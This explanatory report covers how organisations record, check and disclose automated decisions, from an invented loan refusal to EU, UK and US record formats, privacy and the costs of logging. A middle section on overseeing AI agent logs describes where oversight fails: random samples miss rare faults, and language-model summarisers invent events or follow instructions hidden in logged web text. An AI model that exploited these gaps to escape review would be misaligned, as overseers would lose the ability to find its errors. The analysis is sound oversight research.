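The lawyer can't easily tell whether the lender buried the page on purpose or never thought about who would read the file. In either case, an index or a list of the pages about each input would help her, but getting fewer pages might not. Cobbe and colleagues, who apply the paradox to automated decisions, warn that an incomplete record that happens to show one problem can lead readers to look for the cause in the wrong place.

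### Ten questions about a single decision

Brandes proposes choosing what to record about a single decision according to what a reader must do with the record. The reader must be able to explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. Each is included because a reader who could answer only the other nine would be unable to do at least one of the four things.

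The table applies the questions to the invented applicant, who asked the lender to make allowance for two payments missed during a hospital stay. Suppose the lender's rules excuse payments missed through illness if the borrower catches up "promptly" afterwards.

| Question | Answer for the invented refusal | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | The applicant asked the lender to disregard two missed payments because of illness. | Explain, repeat, challenge |
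| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | The rules don't define "promptly". | Explain, limit |
| 3. What material was the decision based on? | The hospital letter, the payment dates and the score of 80. | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | The operator, who has authority to override scores. | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Under the rule on illness; the operator judged that ten weeks was not prompt. | Explain, repeat, challenge |
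| 6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | A refusal, for this application only. | All four |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | That the applicant could have paid on time. | Limit |
| 8. What must stay true for the result to hold? | Both missed payments belong to the applicant. | Limit, challenge |
| 9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Anyone can recompute the score; another operator might judge the ten weeks differently. | Repeat |
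| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | The applicant can send new evidence or dispute a payment by writing to the review team. | Challenge |

The eighth answer may be the most valuable to this applicant because it records that the refusal depends on both payments being the applicant's own. Anyone who learns that one payment was a stranger's then knows that the refusal no longer has a basis.

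The second question limits how often an organisation needs such a record. Brandes thinks an ordinary log entry is enough if nothing was in doubt. The lender would need only the usual case file for an applicant who sent no letter and scored 80. It could reserve the longer record for cases in which an operator used her judgment, which would be a small share if most applications arrive without a letter.

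### What software can check

An organisation with thousands of these records will want software to check them. Software can confirm that every field has an entry and that the entries don't contradict one another, but it usually can't determine whether they are specific or true.

Brandes tested this on records in a format he had designed earlier. The format's built-in check accepted a record in which all 19 fields for answers to the ten questions were empty. He then made 164 copies of three sound records and put one defect in each copy. The check rejected the 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions, such as a rule that relied on evidence the record didn't list.

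Brandes wrote three more checks, which caught all of those defects. They were bound to, because he designed the checks and the defects together, and he doesn't present the result as an estimate of how well the checks would work on real records.

Even the full set of checks accepts empty phrases, such as "in line with lending policy" as an answer to the fifth question. The sample records that came with Brandes's own format passed every check, although they used identical words to describe how to challenge a decision for five different subjects. Software can detect such boilerplate by comparing many records, but not by examining one.

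Nobody can establish from a record alone whether it is true. Brandes rewrote one record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and it still passed every check. Catching this requires comparing the record with another that the decision-maker didn't write. For example, if an operator at the invented lender claims to have weighed the hospital letter, the lender can look at the software's log to see whether she opened it.

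A record can also be complete and true when the decision is wrong. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after the trial had started. The record included the planned start date, which was later than the change. The checks found nothing wrong, but a reader who applied the rule to the two dates would see the mistake and know where to object.

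### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Brandes also applied his questions to a format he had no part in designing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict posts or accounts must submit a statement of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. On 16 November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements.

By Brandes's count, the format's 35 fields fully cover four of the ten questions: what material the platform considered, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. They partly cover two more. The format identifies the content but doesn't separately record what anyone alleged about it, and only a yes-or-no field on whether the content is illegal can show what a decision doesn't establish. No field covers the other four: why the matter was in doubt, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can repeat it, and how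 to challenge it.

The last of these gaps is less serious than it looks because only the public version lacks a field for redress. Platforms must tell the affected user how to seek it, but Brandes didn't examine the statements that users received.

He then read 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. All covered who decided and what the result was. The format has a field for explaining why the content fell under the rule, but 18 statements gave no such explanation in free text. None named a way to challenge the decision. One of the better statements explained that the platform had removed a browser extension because it requested two permissions it didn't use. In a different statement, someone had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

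This is a small study by a single author who also wrote the questions. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but nobody else graded them independently. The figure of 18 rises to 24 under a stricter rule for reading the text, which was adopted partway through the grading. Brandes took one statement from each platform, mostly from a single day, so neither figure can be used to estimate how many of the 4.7 billion statements have the same gap.

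His finding about the format is more reliable, because anyone can check it by comparing the 35 fields with the ten questions. Nobody has tested whether people who receive a record that covers all ten can better explain or challenge a decision.

### The UK's two-tier record

Full answers to ten questions are more than many readers want. A layered record puts a short summary before the detail, so readers can stop when they know enough. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies use to publish information about their algorithmic tools, has two tiers. The first is a short, plain-language summary for the public of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. The second gives specialists more detail, such as who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses and what risks it poses.

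If the invented lender were a British public body, an applicant could learn from the summary that the lender scores applications with a points table and that an operator can override the score. A researcher could then read how the lender built and tested the table. Because public bodies fill in the same headings, the researcher could also compare this tool with others, which is much harder when every organisation uses its own format.

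Both tiers describe the tool rather than any one decision. Neither would contain the applicant's missed payments, so the applicant would still need the case file. The lender could print a link to the published record in its refusal letters, since most applicants would otherwise have no reason to suspect that the record exists.

Many people will read only the summary, so it should mention any weakness that would give them a reason to look further. For example, if the software sometimes matches payments by name alone, and this appears only in the specialist tier, the people best placed to notice a stranger's payment will probably never learn of it.

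Organisations can also use a summary to discourage people from examining the full information. Stohl and colleagues point out that audiences who have been given a selective briefing are less likely to examine the full information when it arrives, because they think they know what it contains.

### Thirty-one facts about a medical alert

A US rule tried layers on a large scale for predictive tools in electronic health records, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 items of information about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The items included who built the tool, who paid for it, whom it was meant for, its known risks, the data it was trained on and how well it performed.

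According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the software had to provide this information in plain language, on the screen, in a further layer that users could open, or through a link. A nurse could therefore see the alert by itself and open the rest if she wanted to.

In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which writes the certification rules, proposed to drop the requirement entirely. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

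ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still drops the 31 items. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC dropped the items because developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

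That is plausible, since someone responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data. But the evidence is second-hand and comes from companies that have less work to do because of the change. It also covers only clinical users, who may not be the readers who most needed the information.

The certification criterion suggests that those readers were the few people who chose which tools to activate. Under the text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" make that choice. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinical users and a committee of five that chooses its tools. If all five read the 31 items and only 20 of the clinical users do, about 99% of the staff have not read the information, but everyone who chose the tools has.

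The objections to the change support this view. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians complained that without standard disclosures they would have to do more of the vetting of AI tools themselves. Vetting happens before anyone uses a tool, so a count of the clinicians who opened the information would largely miss the people who vet. The complaints suggest that hospitals wanted the 31 items for vetting, though they don't prove that many committees read them.

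Hospitals can still ask developers for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group will presumably find this easier than a small rural clinic, and developers may answer in formats that are hard to compare. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule.

Clinicians' lack of interest was a good reason to change the layers. ONC could, for example, have kept the full list for the people who choose tools and required only one or two items on the clinician's screen, such as the kinds of patient for whom the alert is unreliable.

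### When one task has thousands of steps

The 31 items describe a tool, so one set can serve all its users. But an AI agent adds to its records with every task, and a single task can involve thousands of steps. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its investigation of an incident that involved more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at one minute each would take 29 forty-hour weeks.

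Overseers of such records have to decide which entries to read. They can read a random sample, which is a good way to estimate how often something happens but a poor way to find a rare event. Suppose an overseer reads 500 of 70,000 entries, chosen at random. If 1% of the entries show a fault, the sample will contain about five of them, and the chance of missing them all is less than 1%. If only seven entries show the fault, there is a 95% chance that the sample will contain none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven, the overseer would have to read more than 24,000 entries.

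Sampling whole tasks can also reveal errors that sampling single steps would miss. Suppose the invented lender uses an agent to collect payment histories. The agent searches for the applicant's name, finds two people, selects one and copies a missed payment into the file. Each step looks normal by itself, so only someone who reads them together will notice that the selected person's date of birth differs from the applicant's.

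The lender could sample more heavily where mistakes matter most, for example among refusals just below the pass mark. It should still choose some tasks at random, because a rule for selecting suspicious cases can find only the kinds of fault somebody expected.

### Indexes and searches

An index sorts a log's entries under fixed headings, such as the applicant, the software the agent called and the version of the model, so the overseer doesn't have to read the log from start to finish. But someone has to choose the headings in advance. If none of them covers how a lender's agent matched payments to people, the lender can't use the index to find every match made by name alone.

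The meaning of a heading can also change. Stohl and colleagues mention official statistics that mislead anyone who doesn't know that the government has redefined a category. The same could happen at the lender if "override" meant a reversed refusal until June and any altered score after that. An overseer would see a sudden rise in overrides even though the operators were behaving as before. The index should therefore include a dated list of definitions.

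When an agent passes part of a task to another agent, the second agent's steps may carry a different reference number. If nothing links the two numbers, an overseer who looks up the application will find only part of what happened.

An overseer can search a record that has no headings, but has to guess the right words. Suppose 50 entries concern mistaken identity, and a search for "wrong person" returns 40 entries, of which 30 are relevant. The overseer can read and discard the ten irrelevant entries, but can't see the 20 relevant ones that the search missed, perhaps because the agent wrote "low identity confidence" instead. A search with no results is especially easy to mistake for proof that nothing went wrong.

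### Summaries by language models

A language model can match "low identity confidence" with "wrong person" as descriptions of the same problem, and it can condense a long log into a page of prose. Its mistakes are harder to notice than a search tool's, because the page will read well even when it is inaccurate.

A very long log may not fit into the model at once. Software then has to divide it into batches and have the model summarise each batch, then summarise the summaries. With batches of 100, an overseer's 70,000 entries become 700 summaries, then seven, then one. If an unusual detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 73% chance of reaching the final summary. A connection between two distant entries can be much less likely to survive. If the applicant's date of birth is in one batch and the stranger's is in another, the model may drop both as unimportant before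 comparing them.

A summary can also describe events that didn't happen. The model may report a likely event as fact, or accept an agent's stated reasons without checking them against what the agent did. Logs can include text from web pages and documents that the agent read, and the model may follow instructions hidden in that text instead of summarising it.

If every sentence in a summary links to the log entries behind it, overseers can catch many invented claims by opening a few links and checking whether the entries support the sentences. This doesn't reveal omissions, because an event left out of the summary has no link to open. To find omissions, overseers have to start from the log. They can pick entries at random and check whether the summary covers them, or add known events to a copy of the log and check whether a summary of that copy includes them. A second model could write its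 own summary for comparison, but it may well overlook the same things.

Another approach is to have the agent write short structured records as it works. Brandes describes TRACE, a format that requires such a record for every lasting change. Each record has fields for a claim, the evidence for it, possible objections and a verdict. If an agent takes 2,000 steps on a loan application and only six of them make lasting changes, an overseer could begin with the records of those six.

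These records have the same limits as the answers to Brandes's ten questions. Software can check whether the fields are consistent but not whether they are true. An important mistake may also be in a step that changed nothing by itself, such as reading the wrong person's payment history, so the overseer needs a way to trace the six records back to the steps behind them.

### Why the original log has to survive

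Samples, indexes, searches and summaries all leave things out, and usually only the original log shows what is missing. The lender's summaries might cover only how many applications its agent processes and refuses. A year later, someone discovers that the agent has been matching payments by name alone. If the lender still has the logs, it can search them and write to every applicant affected. If it kept only the summaries, it cannot tell whom to contact.

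The log also lets people settle disputes about the summary. A lawyer who thinks a summary is wrong needs to compare it with the log, and so does a lender who wants to show that it is right. The log therefore has to stay as the software wrote it. Corrections and comments belong in a separate file that refers to the original entries.

Even an unaltered log may be incomplete. Brandes cites Zhao and colleagues, who show that if the organisation under examination is the only one that keeps the records, those records can't establish that nothing is missing. Technical protection against tampering doesn't solve this, because it protects only the entries that someone wrote.

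An overseer can check a record against one kept by somebody else. For example, the lender's log might contain three requests to a credit agency for the applicant's payment history, while the agency's own log contains four. The comparison wouldn't show what the extra request was for, but the overseer would know to ask about it.

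## What are the costs and side effects of keeping detailed records?

If the invented lender keeps its original logs for years, it also keeps hospital letters, strangers' payment histories and a minute-by-minute account of each operator's work. Someone could leak this material or use it for another purpose, and operators may work differently because they know about the log. Organisations also object that detailed records cost money and help people cheat. Some of these concerns are reasons to record less, while others are only reasons to limit who sees the records.

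### A survey of 100 practitioners

The best available evidence on the effects of record-keeping inside organisations comes from Chappidi and colleagues. They recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After a short screening survey, they questioned 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The 100 came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

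| What respondents said about their organisation | Respondents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| Staff tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
| It must record things it would prefer not to | 16 |
| It has found problems in its records | 16 |
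| It fails to record things it should or would like to | 15 |

Of the 58 respondents who reported a change in the organisation, 50 called it positive, and some mentioned better compliance or efficiency. One wrote that employees had become more careful when entering orders and customer details.

Nearly as many respondents thought their organisation recorded too little as thought it had to record too much. An organisation's reluctance to record something is also only weak evidence that the record would be useless. The invented lender might prefer not to record that its operators have only three minutes per application, but an auditor would want to know.

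The 16 reports of problems included missing details, irrelevant information and entries that nobody could reconcile. The true number may be higher, because an organisation finds such problems only if it looks for them.

The survey is better evidence that these side effects occur than of how common they are. Nobody checked the respondents' accounts against the records, or compared their organisations with others that keep fewer records. People who build or manage a system may also misjudge how its users feel about being recorded. The 23 reports of resistance don't show whether one employee or a whole department resisted.

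### How recording changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues call the process behind these effects accountability capture. They adapted the idea from Agre, who argued in the 1990s that organisations have to rearrange work before computers can track it. The process has five phases.

Suppose the lender wants evidence that operators consider the letters applicants send. It first studies the operators' work and breaks it into units, such as opening an attachment or overriding a score (analysis). It then defines which sequences of units count as a proper review (articulation), requires operators to work that way (imposition) and has the software log each step (instrumentation). Finally, managers examine the logs and adjust the requirements (elaboration).

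Work that doesn't fit the record's categories is left out or misdescribed. If the override screen offers four reasons and illness isn't one of them, an operator who wants to adjust a score because of a hospital stay has to pick a false reason or leave the score unchanged. Anyone who later analysed the recorded reasons would have neat but misleading data.

People also adjust to being recorded. A log entry showing that an operator opened the hospital letter is fairly good evidence that she read it. Once operators learn that managers check the log, however, some may open every letter for two seconds without reading it. Chappidi and colleagues describe how some employees similarly responded to office attendance rules by "coffee badging", which means swiping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon then began to count only visits of at least two hours.

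One respondent in the survey described a more serious case, in which staff made "mass changes" to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. An auditor who copied the records during the audit would have seen nothing wrong. A log of every change would have revealed both alterations, as would a comparison with copies made on dates the staff couldn't predict.

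Logging every change also means watching staff more closely. Some respondents described employees who had become depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18% agreed that re-use of the data was a concern for their record-keeping, although 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.

This kind of re-use could make the lender's decisions worse. If an operator thinks her manager will hold each override against her, she may stop overriding scores, even when an applicant has a good case. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers. The lender could give managers only team totals and let an auditor see what each operator did, though managers would then find it harder to notice an operator who never opens a letter. The risk to staff is therefore mainly a reason to restrict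 who uses the records and for what, rather than to stop keeping them.

### Border gates that delete their evidence

Privacy is a stronger reason to record less. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need (data minimisation) and to keep it only as long as they need it (storage limitation). Under these principles, the automated passport gates that Beaudouin and colleagues discuss should generally keep no record of why a match failed, even though a wrongly rejected traveller may want an explanation.

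The *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* from Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommend keeping a minimum of anonymised data about each crossing, such as the traveller's nationality. They advise against storing passport numbers or other identifying data without proper justification. When a match fails, an officer decides what to do next, and can send the traveller to a manual check or, in some systems, open the gate.

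The missing record is less serious because the traveller is still there with the passport, so the officer can repeat the comparison. Most people whom a gate wrongly rejects presumably lose only a few minutes. The gate could also give them a simple explanation without storing anything. The guidelines mention several causes of failure that software might detect immediately, including strong light behind the traveller, too much movement and looking in the wrong direction. A gate could show the likely cause on its screen and then delete the image.

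Deleting records causes more trouble when the traveller doesn't carry the photo that the gate compares with their face. According to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*, gates at Manchester Airport matched British travellers' faces with government databases during a three-week trial, so nobody had to show a passport. If a database contained the wrong photo, an officer could check the traveller's passport and let them through without anyone discovering the error. The traveller would then fail at the gate on every trip.

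Deletion also makes it harder to check for bias. This became an issue in the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In the vast majority of cases, the police deleted the data almost immediately.

To check for bias, a police officer reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of use. The software was right in 82 cases and wrong in 208. The false alerts involved 124 men and 84 women, and nearly all the people in both the true and the false alerts were white. He concluded that he had seen no bias. The Court of Appeal found this insufficient, because he didn't know the sex or race of everyone who had passed the cameras.

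A calculation with invented crowd sizes shows why that matters. If 60,000 men and 40,000 women had walked past, the software would have wrongly flagged about 0.21% of each. If the crowd had been 80,000 men and 20,000 women, it would have wrongly flagged 0.16% of the men and 0.42% of the women. The same 208 false alerts could therefore come from a system that wrongly flags men and women at the same rate, or from one that wrongly flags women almost three times as often as men.

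The police deleted the data as a safeguard, and the judges accepted that this left them unable to obtain the missing figures. The judges still held that the police had not done everything they reasonably could to look for bias. Saunders' *Police use of Automatic Facial Recognition software found unlawful*, a law firm's account of the case, adds that the court thought immediate deletion should be a legal requirement. A police force therefore has to find a way to test its software without keeping every face.

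It could test the software on volunteers who let it keep their images, or have observers count passing men and women without photographing them. Volunteers may look at the camera more than shoppers do, and observers can misjudge someone's race. But Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the judgment as part of a trend in which courts expect governments, rather than the public, to do the testing. On that view, a privacy safeguard doesn't excuse a public body from finding out how its system treats people.

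### Ways to protect privacy and keep some evidence

The simplest compromise is to keep data for only a short time. According to Gatwick Airport's *Biometric ID*, the airport keeps passengers' biometric images for 48 hours. That helps someone who complains the same day, but not someone who waits until after a week's holiday to seek advice. People may take months to notice an error with a loan.

Another option is to let people hold their own data. EDPB (2024), an opinion from the board of EU data protection regulators, considered airport checkpoints that compare each passenger's face with a template stored only on their own phone. It concluded that this could be lawful if the data were deleted shortly after each match and the airport could show that nothing less intrusive would work as well. This arrangement leaves no central collection of templates for a thief to steal, but also none for an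 auditor who wants to test the system on thousands of passengers.

An organisation that keeps detailed records can restrict access to them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents, warns against solving gaps in logs by retaining everything. It instead proposes a single record of an agent's actions from which different people get different views. At the lender, a developer could see the errors without the names, and an applicant could see what the lender did with their own data. Separate views don't protect anyone if the full record leaks. Whoever designs the views also decides what each reader can't see, so an outsider with a serious complaint needs some way to get more.

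Pseudonyms replace each person's name with a code that keeps their entries together, and the key linking codes to names is stored separately. An auditor can still count refusals, and an investigator with permission can use the key to find the applicant. But if the lender's software gave the applicant and the stranger the same code because they share a name, the log would show one person with two missed payments, and no one could detect the mistake without the original names and dates of birth. Pseudonyms also do little to protect people in photographs, since a face can identify someone without a name.

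An organisation can also delete records by default but keep any that someone disputes. A border gate could offer rejected travellers a button that saves their image for 30 days. This limits the loss of privacy to people who want the evidence, but it helps only those who learn of the decision before the record is deleted. The disputed cases would also be a poor sample for measuring bias, because some groups may complain more readily than others.

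A small random sample would fill part of that gap. The Frontex guidelines allow limited, temporary storage of live facial images for quality control, with safeguards. If an airport with a million crossings a year kept images from one in a hundred, it would collect 10,000. Suppose the gates rejected 10% of 1,000 dark-skinned travellers in the sample and 5% of the other 9,000. That difference would be far too large to be explained by chance. But someone would have to record people's skin colour, and the 10,000 travellers would bear a privacy risk for the benefit of the rest.

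All these remedies require someone to decide what happens to the logs. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that organisations have tended to store every kind of log in case they need to prove that they complied with data protection law. In 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging too much about people's requests to have their data deleted. The paper recommends keeping deleted data out of logs, storing only what is essential and setting an expiry date. The lender could log an application's number and the date it was deleted, without copying the applicant's details.

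Governments can also require organisations to keep too much data. A 2006 EU directive made telecom operators keep traffic data for up to two years. Beaudouin and colleagues report that the Court of Justice later struck it down as a disproportionate interference with privacy. Recorded data can harm people if it leaks or is put to a new use, even if the organisation never intended to disclose it, so privacy is an argument against recording data as well as against disclosing it.

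### Storage and staff time

Sources disagree about how much logging costs. Beaudouin and colleagues (2020) describe it as straightforward but very costly, whereas *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* calls logs relatively inexpensive to generate and store. Neither gives a price, and the cost depends heavily on what is logged. If each loan decision takes up 10 kilobytes, a million decisions need only 10 gigabytes, but Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. Logging can also slow down a system that has to respond immediately.

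Organisations can estimate many of the costs and side effects of logging before they build anything. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for complying with the EU's AI Act, with questions about how detailed the logs should be, how storage will scale as they grow and whether logging will affect performance. If the full log costs too much, the organisation can drop bulky items such as video and keep the inputs, the result and the system version.

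For the lender, staff time probably matters more than storage. In the survey, 47% of organisations still kept some records by hand. Writing a two-minute note on each of 10,000 applications would take operators about 333 hours, compared with about 17 hours if they wrote notes only on the 5% that required judgment.

These costs are a reason not to record bulky or routine material that nobody is likely to need. They are a much weaker argument against disclosure, because the lender has already paid for the record by the time someone asks to see it, though it may still have to spend time removing other people's data before sharing it.

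### Gaming the criteria

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that a system for detecting fraud or money laundering should stay secret, because criminals could otherwise work out how to avoid it. Search engines face a similar problem with websites that manipulate their rankings. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much gaming results from disclosure.

The risk depends on whether people can change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. If the lender published its points table, some borrowers might start paying on time, which the lender would welcome. But the applicant who scored 80 could reach the pass mark by claiming eight years at their address instead of four. The lender could prevent this by checking addresses, which it needs to do anyway because applicants can guess that a stable address helps.

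Secrecy also gives a lender little protection against fraud when its scoring system is simple. If three applicants with different circumstances pool their inputs and total scores, and suspect that the score is a simple sum, they can usually work out the points for all three factors by solving three equations.

Fraud detection is a harder case because people who know the precise rule can avoid triggering it. Suppose a welfare office investigates anyone who deposits more than £500 in cash in a month. If it published the threshold, a fraudster could deposit £490. The office therefore has good reason not to publish the number, but it still needs to record it and let a court or regulator examine it.

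In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on the secrecy of software that the Dutch government used to predict social security fraud. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the court found that people couldn't challenge the risk reports without an explanation, and that the judges couldn't check whether the system discriminated. So even where the danger of people gaming the system is greatest, it doesn't justify keeping the method from everyone.

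Some laws require only partial disclosure. EU rules require online platforms to describe the main parameters behind their rankings, based on actual data about how much each one matters, but don't require them to reveal the detailed workings or trade secrets. French law goes further for government decisions, requiring that people who ask be told which parameters the software used in their case and the weight of each. These rules show that legislators consider partial disclosure workable, but they aren't evidence that it never leads to gaming.

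### Attackers and claims of secrecy

Detailed documentation can help attackers find a weakness, such as the lighting in which a border gate makes mistakes. That is a reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from independent experts who test the gates. Frontex recommends that such experts try to break into the gates during the pilot and regularly afterwards, and says they need access to do this properly. Without the details, they might miss a weakness, which could then remain until a criminal found it.

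Attackers can also target the records. A log may contain passwords or private documents, and the software that writes it can have security flaws. Chappidi and colleagues mention log4j, a popular logging tool whose vulnerability put many systems at risk. These dangers are reasons to leave passwords out of logs, limit other sensitive data and protect what is recorded. Restricting disclosure isn't enough, because attackers may be able to read logs that were never disclosed to them.

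Organisations' claims to secrecy are often broader than the risk behind them. In the South Wales case, the manufacturer said that the exact makeup, scale and sources of its training data were commercially sensitive, though it did reveal that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. An expert witness replied that nobody could rule out bias without properly evaluating the data's demographic makeup. A breakdown by sex and race seems unlikely to let a competitor copy the software or help a suspect avoid the cameras. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but held that it didn't relieve the police of their duty to check for bias.

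Beaudouin and colleagues also point out that source code, which companies are often keen to protect, adds little to most explanations. A company can therefore often explain its decisions without revealing its code. An overseer who is told that disclosure would be dangerous can ask which item is dangerous, who could exploit it and how. The lender may have a good answer for its fraud-check rules, but not for the payment history it attributes to the applicant.
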